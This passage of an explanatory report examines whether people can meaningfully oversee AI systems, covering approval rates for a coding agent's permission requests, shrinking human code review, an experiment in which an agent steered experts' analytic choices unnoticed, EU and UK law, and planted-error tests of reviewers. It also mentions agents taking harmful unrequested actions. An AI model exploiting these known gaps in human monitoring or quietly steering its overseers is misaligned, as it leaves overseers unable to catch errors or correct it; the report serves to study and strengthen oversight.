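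| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. The fall in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not much worse, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI procedure also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

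Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The trial is still far stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment because it followed real patients for two years.

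The radiologists' task was very different from approving a finished budget. They examined the images themselves, and the AI pointed them to places where something might be wrong. ALEX-3, by contrast, presents its figures as correct. Sorting the mammograms by risk may also have reduced the low-prevalence effect, because cancer is more common among the high-risk images that get a second reader. A company could copy this by having a separate system score each budget for risk and two people check the riskiest ones.

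The trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, which Schlicker and colleagues cite, covered experiments that did include an AI-only comparison. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

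Later results mostly fit that pattern. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), every worker became more accurate with advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. But only 24.7% of them matched the AI's accuracy, and this fell to 18.5% when an HR specialist could see how much they relied on the AI. Being watched made people less willing to use good advice, a drawback of accountability that wouldn't show up in experiments where most of the advice is wrong.

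Sánchez describes a more extreme case, a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without the 2023 model GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes results of this kind partly to doctors who dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Critics argue that if an AI is consistently better at a task, a human reviewer mainly adds noise.

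That is a good argument against letting people overrule a better AI on ordinary cases. It is a weaker argument against human oversight, because a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop a rare disaster. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for success: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The physicians in their study did no better than the AI alone when it was good, and worse than physicians without AI when it was bad.

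Reviewers who see one case at a time may have trouble noticing that a system has deteriorated. Sánchez's review includes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when it scored only 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor results across many patients, because they can see patterns that a busy physician can't.

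The Swedish researchers could measure what their readers missed because they tracked cancers that appeared after a clear result. A company needs similar follow-up to tell whether 17 errors are getting through or 170. It could record every error found after a manager signs a budget, and have someone thoroughly recheck a random sample of signed budgets for errors that nobody has reported.

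## Whether people can still review the work of AI agents

The managers and teachers in the earlier experiments each had a finished piece of work to check. An AI agent, which can use tools to take actions, is harder to review. Suppose ALEX-3 takes 200 steps to draft the travel budget, email department heads about their plans, delete outdated files and book some early flights. The manager could see a request for permission before each step, a running summary, or only the finished budget.

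A manager who approves every action can stop a bad one before it happens, but has to check carefully 200 times. A manager who watches the agent and interrupts it when needed makes fewer decisions, but has to be looking at the right moment. Reviewing the work afterwards takes the least time, but by then ALEX-3 has paid for the flights. The budget may look fine even if ALEX-3 deleted the wrong files while preparing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue for this reason that people can't reliably oversee agents by checking only their output.

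Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface.

### Approving one action after another

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users approved requests without reading them, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all requests if nearly all the actions were safe.

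A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. In an Anthropic coding study, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor each got one permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), and the testers refused only 6 of the ones it allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%).

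The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they risked little by approving a dangerous command. Programmers whose own database was at risk would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, and it published the result to support replacing permission requests with the automated check, which has been the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans since August 2026. But even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss about 60%.

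Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared them to emergency room staff, who run to every beeping machine on their first day and stop responding after enough false alarms.

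Brandwine would instead make a named person responsible for everything an agent does, even when nobody approves the individual steps. Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so its logs show that the agent acted on Eric's behalf, not that Eric acted. It also limits what agents can do and uses automated safeguards. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit if customers stopped approving every step. Brandwine could still be right about repetition, which fits the research on how people miss rare targets. But as discussed earlier, naming an owner doesn't help that person find the error.

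By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that users still received.

Users were much more willing to object to a plan, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code proposed for approval. This suggests that they were reading the plans. It doesn't show that they found mistakes, because some may have changed their minds about what they wanted. A plan also presents the whole job at once, whereas one request in a long series might show only a command to move a file.

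### Watching and interrupting

Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. More experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The Decoder reads the same data more sceptically, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users left more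 than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

Interruptions could increase without anyone paying more attention, because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has switched off the requests has to interrupt. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In about 32%, people provided missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

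Watching an agent work is practical for most turns, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. It is much less practical for the longest turns, because few managers would watch ALEX-3 move files for 45 minutes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Giving up individual approvals makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a manager who approved only irreversible actions would see one or two requests in a job of 200 steps and could read them carefully. This works only if the software identifies those actions correctly. Whether deleting a file is reversible, for example, may depend on whether the company has a backup.

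People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks have too many steps to approve individually, and that experienced users may give agents more complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible, and a complex task isn't necessarily a risky one. Still, if people were carefully choosing what to check, one would not expect them to be less involved in complex tasks.

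The usage data don't show whether people who give fewer approvals are neglecting review, because Anthropic counted interventions and not the harmful actions that people failed to stop. In a separate analysis of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check. Users mostly chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the comparison gives no reason to think approving every action is safer.

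### More code than people can read

When nobody supervises the steps, review happens at the end, and finished work can pile up. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which somebody else reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

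At one company, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of roughly 50% to developers' own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the rest came from AI. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains.

The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while its number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews replaced much of the lost human review, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

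The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The calculation is rough because the percentages and totals may not start from exactly the same months.

| What happened to the pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
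| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing than before and commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, but about nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers ran out of time, though a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

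Reviewers don't seem to have neglected changes because an AI wrote them. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The labelled ones were about as likely to receive a human review and got about 9% more comments. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would give. But at this company, the volume of changes probably reduced checking far more than the label did.

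*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use still received a human review, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes, and to 46% for the others.

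Longer changes could explain part of the fall in comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer who still wrote one comment per pull request would leave 43% fewer comments per line. But a reviewer who spends the same time on a longer change also spends less time on each line.

Reviewers increasingly use AI to help them review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code to review may have led people to adopt it. In the survey, 89% said they check whether AI comments are valid, but checking those comments won't reveal faults the AI missed. If the AI that explains a change makes the same mistake as the AI that wrote it, the reviewer may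 approve the mistake with more confidence.

### What a revert rate shows

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as human review declined. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, because if the developers had started shipping much more code that obviously broke the product, they would probably have had to undo more of it.

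The revert rate says much less about how well people review. In a simplified form, it depends on three things:

Revert rate = share of merged changes with a fault × chance that someone notices × chance that they undo the change

Suppose 4% of changes contain a fault, people notice half of these faults, and they undo half of the changes in which they notice one. The revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes later doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, and still undo half of those changes, the revert rate is still 1%. People might well notice a smaller share of faults as they become less familiar with the code. They might also ask an AI to repair a fault quickly when they would once have undone the change.

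The revert rate could also stay the same while review gets worse, if AI agents make fewer faulty changes. Suppose the share of changes with a fault before review falls from 10% to 5%, while the share of faults that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%. Both before and after, 4% of changes contain a fault when developers merge them.

The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays steady. If 1% of pull requests are reverts, a company with 1,000 pull requests has 10, and one with 3,100 has 31. The number matters because customers experience each failure. A revert rate also leaves out security holes that nobody has found and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

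The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, the developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is weak evidence that the code didn't need early repairs, because the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same file.

It is also possible that the lost human reviews had rarely caught the kind of fault that leads to a revert, or that the automated reviewers caught those faults instead. The company expanded automated review as human review declined, so its revert rate isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The company could learn more by planting faults or rechecking a sample of approved changes.

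### When the agent makes the judgement calls

Some of an agent's choices aren't mistakes, so even a perfect check for errors would miss them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on whether experts still make these choices themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) analysed a dataset with Claude Code.

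According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, participants spent about an hour estimating how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The task included four decisions with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

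Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about other options.

The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a manager who carefully considers only ALEX-3's final recommendation may be too late to have much influence on it.

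Following the agent may have been reasonable. Both options were defensible, and participants knew the methods but not the subject, so they may have had little reason to disagree. They might have followed a competent colleague just as often. The agent also seems to have improved the analyses. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

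People also changed positions they had already taken, which is a stronger sign of influence. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched, compared with 7% when it agreed. The 60% probably comes from only a couple of dozen decisions, because the agent had usually given its view before participants took a position. Still, the result suggests that writing down an opinion first, as many researchers recommend, may not protect someone from an agent that argues well.

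When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They may still have known where their ideas came from, because people who justify a choice usually give reasons without naming who suggested them. But someone who reads the explanation later can't tell whether the expert judged independently.

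People may also deny an influence they haven't noticed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents valued properties with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students, but unlike the students, the estate agents mostly didn't admit it. Experience may therefore help a reviewer explain a decision better without making the decision more independent.

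The influence could matter most when many people use the same AI. When assigned no position, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of test runs, according to KIberblick. If twenty teams analysed the cooperative's data with that agent, their agreement might look like strong evidence for one conclusion when it mostly reflected the agent's default choices. A second reviewer who used the same agent would add very little.

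### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, because supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to pursue their own goal, keep track of the agent's plan and judge each action, often while information appears faster than they can read it, so they fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

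These shortcuts also give people less practice at finding errors, so they may gradually lose the skill. They then understand less of what the agent produces and are more tempted to take another shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, the training could reward work for being easy to approve rather than correct.

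The evidence for this cycle is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who describe the job as dull, and research in which people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Neither measures whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer mistakes. The fall in detection among colonoscopists is more relevant, but it concerned doctors working without AI, and something else may have caused it. The part about training is only a prediction.

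Fatigue and skill loss also need different remedies. The testers who missed more dangerous commands late in a session would probably have done better after a break, but a break won't help a manager who has forgotten how to build a travel budget.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it is still working. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them and an incorrect explanation can mislead.

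The most convincing reply is that people have moved their supervision to where it is more useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of the agent per instruction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction.

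This reply works well for permission requests, where people catch so little that they lose almost nothing by no longer reviewing them. It works less well for decisions about how to do the job, such as which statistical method to use. In the experiment on experts, such choices seem to have shaped the final recommendation. If a manager decides that travel spending should fall by 10% but lets ALEX-3 decide what counts as travel, ALEX-3 may be making the more important decision.

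The two sides disagree more about how worried to be than about remedies. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to interrupt people less often. They recommend limiting what an agent can do without approval, automating checks that don't require judgement, and reviewing related actions together. For important decisions, they suggest that the agent offer several options instead of one recommendation.

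Some of Mitchell and colleagues' other proposals would cost an employer more. They recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, and that companies rotate reviewers and remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They also suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. A company could also track whether people spend less time on each review, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for a good measurement instead of a careful review. A reviewer who knows that the company records reading time could leave a document open without reading it.

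At the company whose output doubled, the chief technology officer set a goal for merged pull requests, but that number didn't reflect the decline in human review. He and his colleagues recommend also setting goals for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. ALEX-3's manager, for example, might let it sort files unsupervised, require approval before it spends money, and build one department's budget by hand each year to compare with the agent's version.

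## What the law asks of a human overseer, and how to tell real review from nominal review

ALEX-3's manager can mostly decide how closely to check a travel budget. But if a company in the EU used ALEX-3 to rank job applicants, the law would require someone to oversee it. That requirement doesn't protect applicants if the oversight is nominal, meaning that someone formally approves the AI's work but catches few or none of the errors they are supposed to catch.

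### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

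- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that overseers can stay aware of it, and awareness may not help much. In the tissue-sample experiment, people who used the AI guessed its error rate almost correctly but still followed many of its wrong suggestions.

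Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but neither article limits how many cases one person may review or sets a minimum share of errors to catch.

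These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after those dates, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private company that buys a recruitment system in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet Article 14.

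Companies also have little official guidance on what counts as compliance. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

### Whether "assistant" changes the duty

A high-risk system is still subject to Article 14 even if it's called an assistant. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Requiring human review doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts, but this part follows closely from the Act.

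A provider may claim an exemption if its software only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that profiles applicants can't qualify, but software that puts CVs into a standard format might, whether its provider calls it an assistant or an employee.

The word "assistant" could add to a provider's duties, because the European Commission would judge a system's purpose partly from its sales materials. If a company advertises a general "office assistant" for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system may count as high-risk. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service won't help if the advertisements show the assistant ranking job applicants.

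For AI in regulated products, the 2026 amendments come closer to an exception for assistants. Under their preamble, a system intended solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience has no safety function, so it would not be high-risk as a safety component. But this too depends on the system's purpose, so an "assistant" that warns a nurse about a dangerous dose would presumably still have a safety function.

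Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people, including job applicants, whether high-risk AI makes decisions about them or only assists in making them. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, similarly writes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. A company that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to say that a person makes the decision and the software only helps.

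The EU's Court of Justice considered such an argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to pay what they owe. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA*, the agency argued that Article 22 didn't cover it because it assisted its customers. The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

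Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's two main reasons. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and treating the score as only a preparatory step would let companies get around Article 22. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so the person affected doesn't have to invoke it first.

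The ruling may not cover every score, because the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes. A lender whose staff often depart from the score might get a different result, and the court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. Still, SCHUFA's case is the clearest legal answer to whether the word "assistant" matters, because describing the score as assistance did not change the duty.

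The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, although ministers can make regulations about particular cases.

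UK law now generally allows significant automated decisions that don't use especially sensitive data such as health records, as long as people can get information about the decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. If a manager merely clicks "approve" on an AI assistant's choices, the company probably still owes applicants these safeguards. But the word "assistant" may make applicants believe a person has considered their case, so they might not think to ask for human intervention.

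### Whether people can do what the law assumes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight described, when the evidence suggests they can't.

Green also argues that such a policy can do harm. Suppose an agency wants to use a flawed system to detect benefit fraud. Critics object, and the agency replies that an official will make every final decision. This reassures people enough for the system to go ahead, but the official misses most of its errors. The agency and the supplier can then blame the official. Without the promise of human review, the agency might have had to fix the system or abandon it.

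Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This seems right for systems that can take away people's benefits. The proposal is much stricter than Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively but doesn't require published evidence that the actual overseers do so.

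Defenders of human review want it to do more than catch errors. *Better together* treats oversight as a way to achieve fairness, which includes accountability and empathy as well as preventing discrimination. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer might learn that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, which a score may not reflect.

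Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that human oversight is unreliable but argues that oversight depends on relationships between people, not just on one person and a machine. Professionals learn to spot problems partly by asking colleagues, and a convincing AI answer may make them ask less often. A company could therefore have reviewers discuss difficult cases together.

These defences are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't answer Green's objection. A loan officer who could have learned about the parental leave but had no time to ask adds nothing to the decision. Whether a review step deserves its legal weight depends on what the reviewers in that job actually do.

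### Professionals with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

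The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who did well. About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

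Professionals followed the two AIs about equally often. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The researchers had told participants what each AI did, including that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it no less than the fair AI. The warning may have had some effect, but the study couldn't measure it because everyone who used the generic AI had been warned. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that reviewers who know about an AI's bias will cancel it out.

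Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They chose the first applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two points higher, and most would have earned more by always following it. Yet the generic AI changed which gender they favoured. A small, consistent influence, repeated over many decisions, can pass on a bias even when people reject much of the AI's advice.

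In a University of Washington experiment, participants also mirrored a biased AI's choices, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another, and following the AI may have been an easy way to choose.

The European Commission (2025) concludes from the Joint Research Centre's study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for quick online choices between strangers, but it can't show what happens when a recruiter meets the applicants or has to explain each choice. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A law that only gives overseers the power to object would not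 solve either problem.

### Authority, time and independent information

A company can check some conditions for real review without running an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A company can use a checklist to show that review is impossible, but not to show that it works.

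The reviewer needs the authority to reject the AI's output. According to the IAPP article, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. They can test it better by looking at what happened the last few times a reviewer rejected something. If the rejection needed a senior manager's permission, or made the reviewer miss a productivity target, the authority is mainly nominal. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that workplaces penalise the person the AI Act requires, someone who overrides the system. This is an opinion piece, but a company can easily check whether it is true of its own reviewers.

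The time a reviewer has is easier to measure. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018. The car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for any driver to do anything useful. Office reviewers can also have too little time. Suppose a recruiter has two hours a day for 120 applications, and a proper check takes five minutes. The recruiter can properly check only 24 of them, or 20%. Even if each check catches 60% of errors, the review as a whole will catch about 12%.

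The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. If ALEX-3 misreads an applicant's work history and then writes a summary from the misreading, its recommendation and its summary will agree. A reviewer who sees only those two can't find the mistake, however long they look. A company can test whether reviewers check the original application by putting the same error in the recommendation and the summary while leaving the application correct. Only reviewers who open the application could catch the error.

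### Why an approval rate proves little

Companies often know how many AI outputs their reviewers approve, because the software records it. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

Approval rate = 1 − [p × H + (1 − p) × FA]

Here *p* is the share of drafts with an error, *H* (the hit rate) is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer rejects, and *FA* (the false-alarm rate) is the share of sound drafts they reject. Very different values can give the same overall rejection rate, as these invented examples of 1,000 drafts show.

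| Reviewer | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Approval rate | Faulty drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good AI | 20 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Careless, with a worse AI | 100 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 80 |
| Rejects drafts at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98% | 98 |

A lower rate isn't proof of good review either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against the AI and still passed on its bias. If a company gave reviewers a target for rejections, they could meet it by rejecting drafts at random.

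In SCHUFA's case, banks refused almost everyone with a low score, and the court treated this as a sign that the score decided the outcome. In principle, a bank that investigated each applicant thoroughly and always agreed with the score would show the same pattern. It would need other evidence that its staff had made up their own minds, such as records of what they looked at.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

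A company can measure *H* directly by planting errors, because it knows where they are. Suppose it puts one realistic error into each of 50 drafts, mixes these with sound drafts and lets reviewers work as usual. They catch 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%.

Fifty errors are a small sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the plausible range:

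[*x* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*x*(1 − *x*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

With *x* = 0.20 caught, *n* = 50 errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this becomes (0.238 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, or about 11% to 33%. The company can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss at least two-thirds of errors like these, which shows that the review is a weak safeguard, though not quite nominal.

A smaller test can expose the worst cases. If reviewers catch none of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably below about 15%. A more precise estimate requires more planted errors, and even catching 40 of 200 would leave a range of about 15% to 26%.

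The test is much less useful for comparing labels. A company would need to plant about 700 errors under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall as large as the one in the chart companies. Few companies could plant that many, but most could plant enough to find out whether their reviewers catch nearly everything or almost nothing.

Reviewers should also see enough sound drafts for the company to count false alarms, since someone who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors.

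The main burden is preparation. If one draft in ten contains a planted error, 50 errors require 500 drafts, or about 42 hours of review at five minutes each. Reviewers would do much of that work anyway, but somebody has to write believable errors, keep a record of them and remove every one before the drafts go into use. A planted error that is left in could keep an applicant from getting a job. For decisions about people, using copies of closed cases is safer.

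The score also applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a test made of errors that are easy to write may overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Adding errors can make people more alert, as it did in the visual search experiments, and reviewers who suspect a test may check more carefully until the test ends. The interval is too narrow if the errors resemble one another, because a reviewer who misses one will tend to miss the rest. A company should plant several kinds of error and report the results for each.

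No law sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and a single minimum for every task wouldn't make sense. Catching 20% of errors may be acceptable when they are typos in job descriptions, but it gives applicants little protection when the errors are wrongful rejections.

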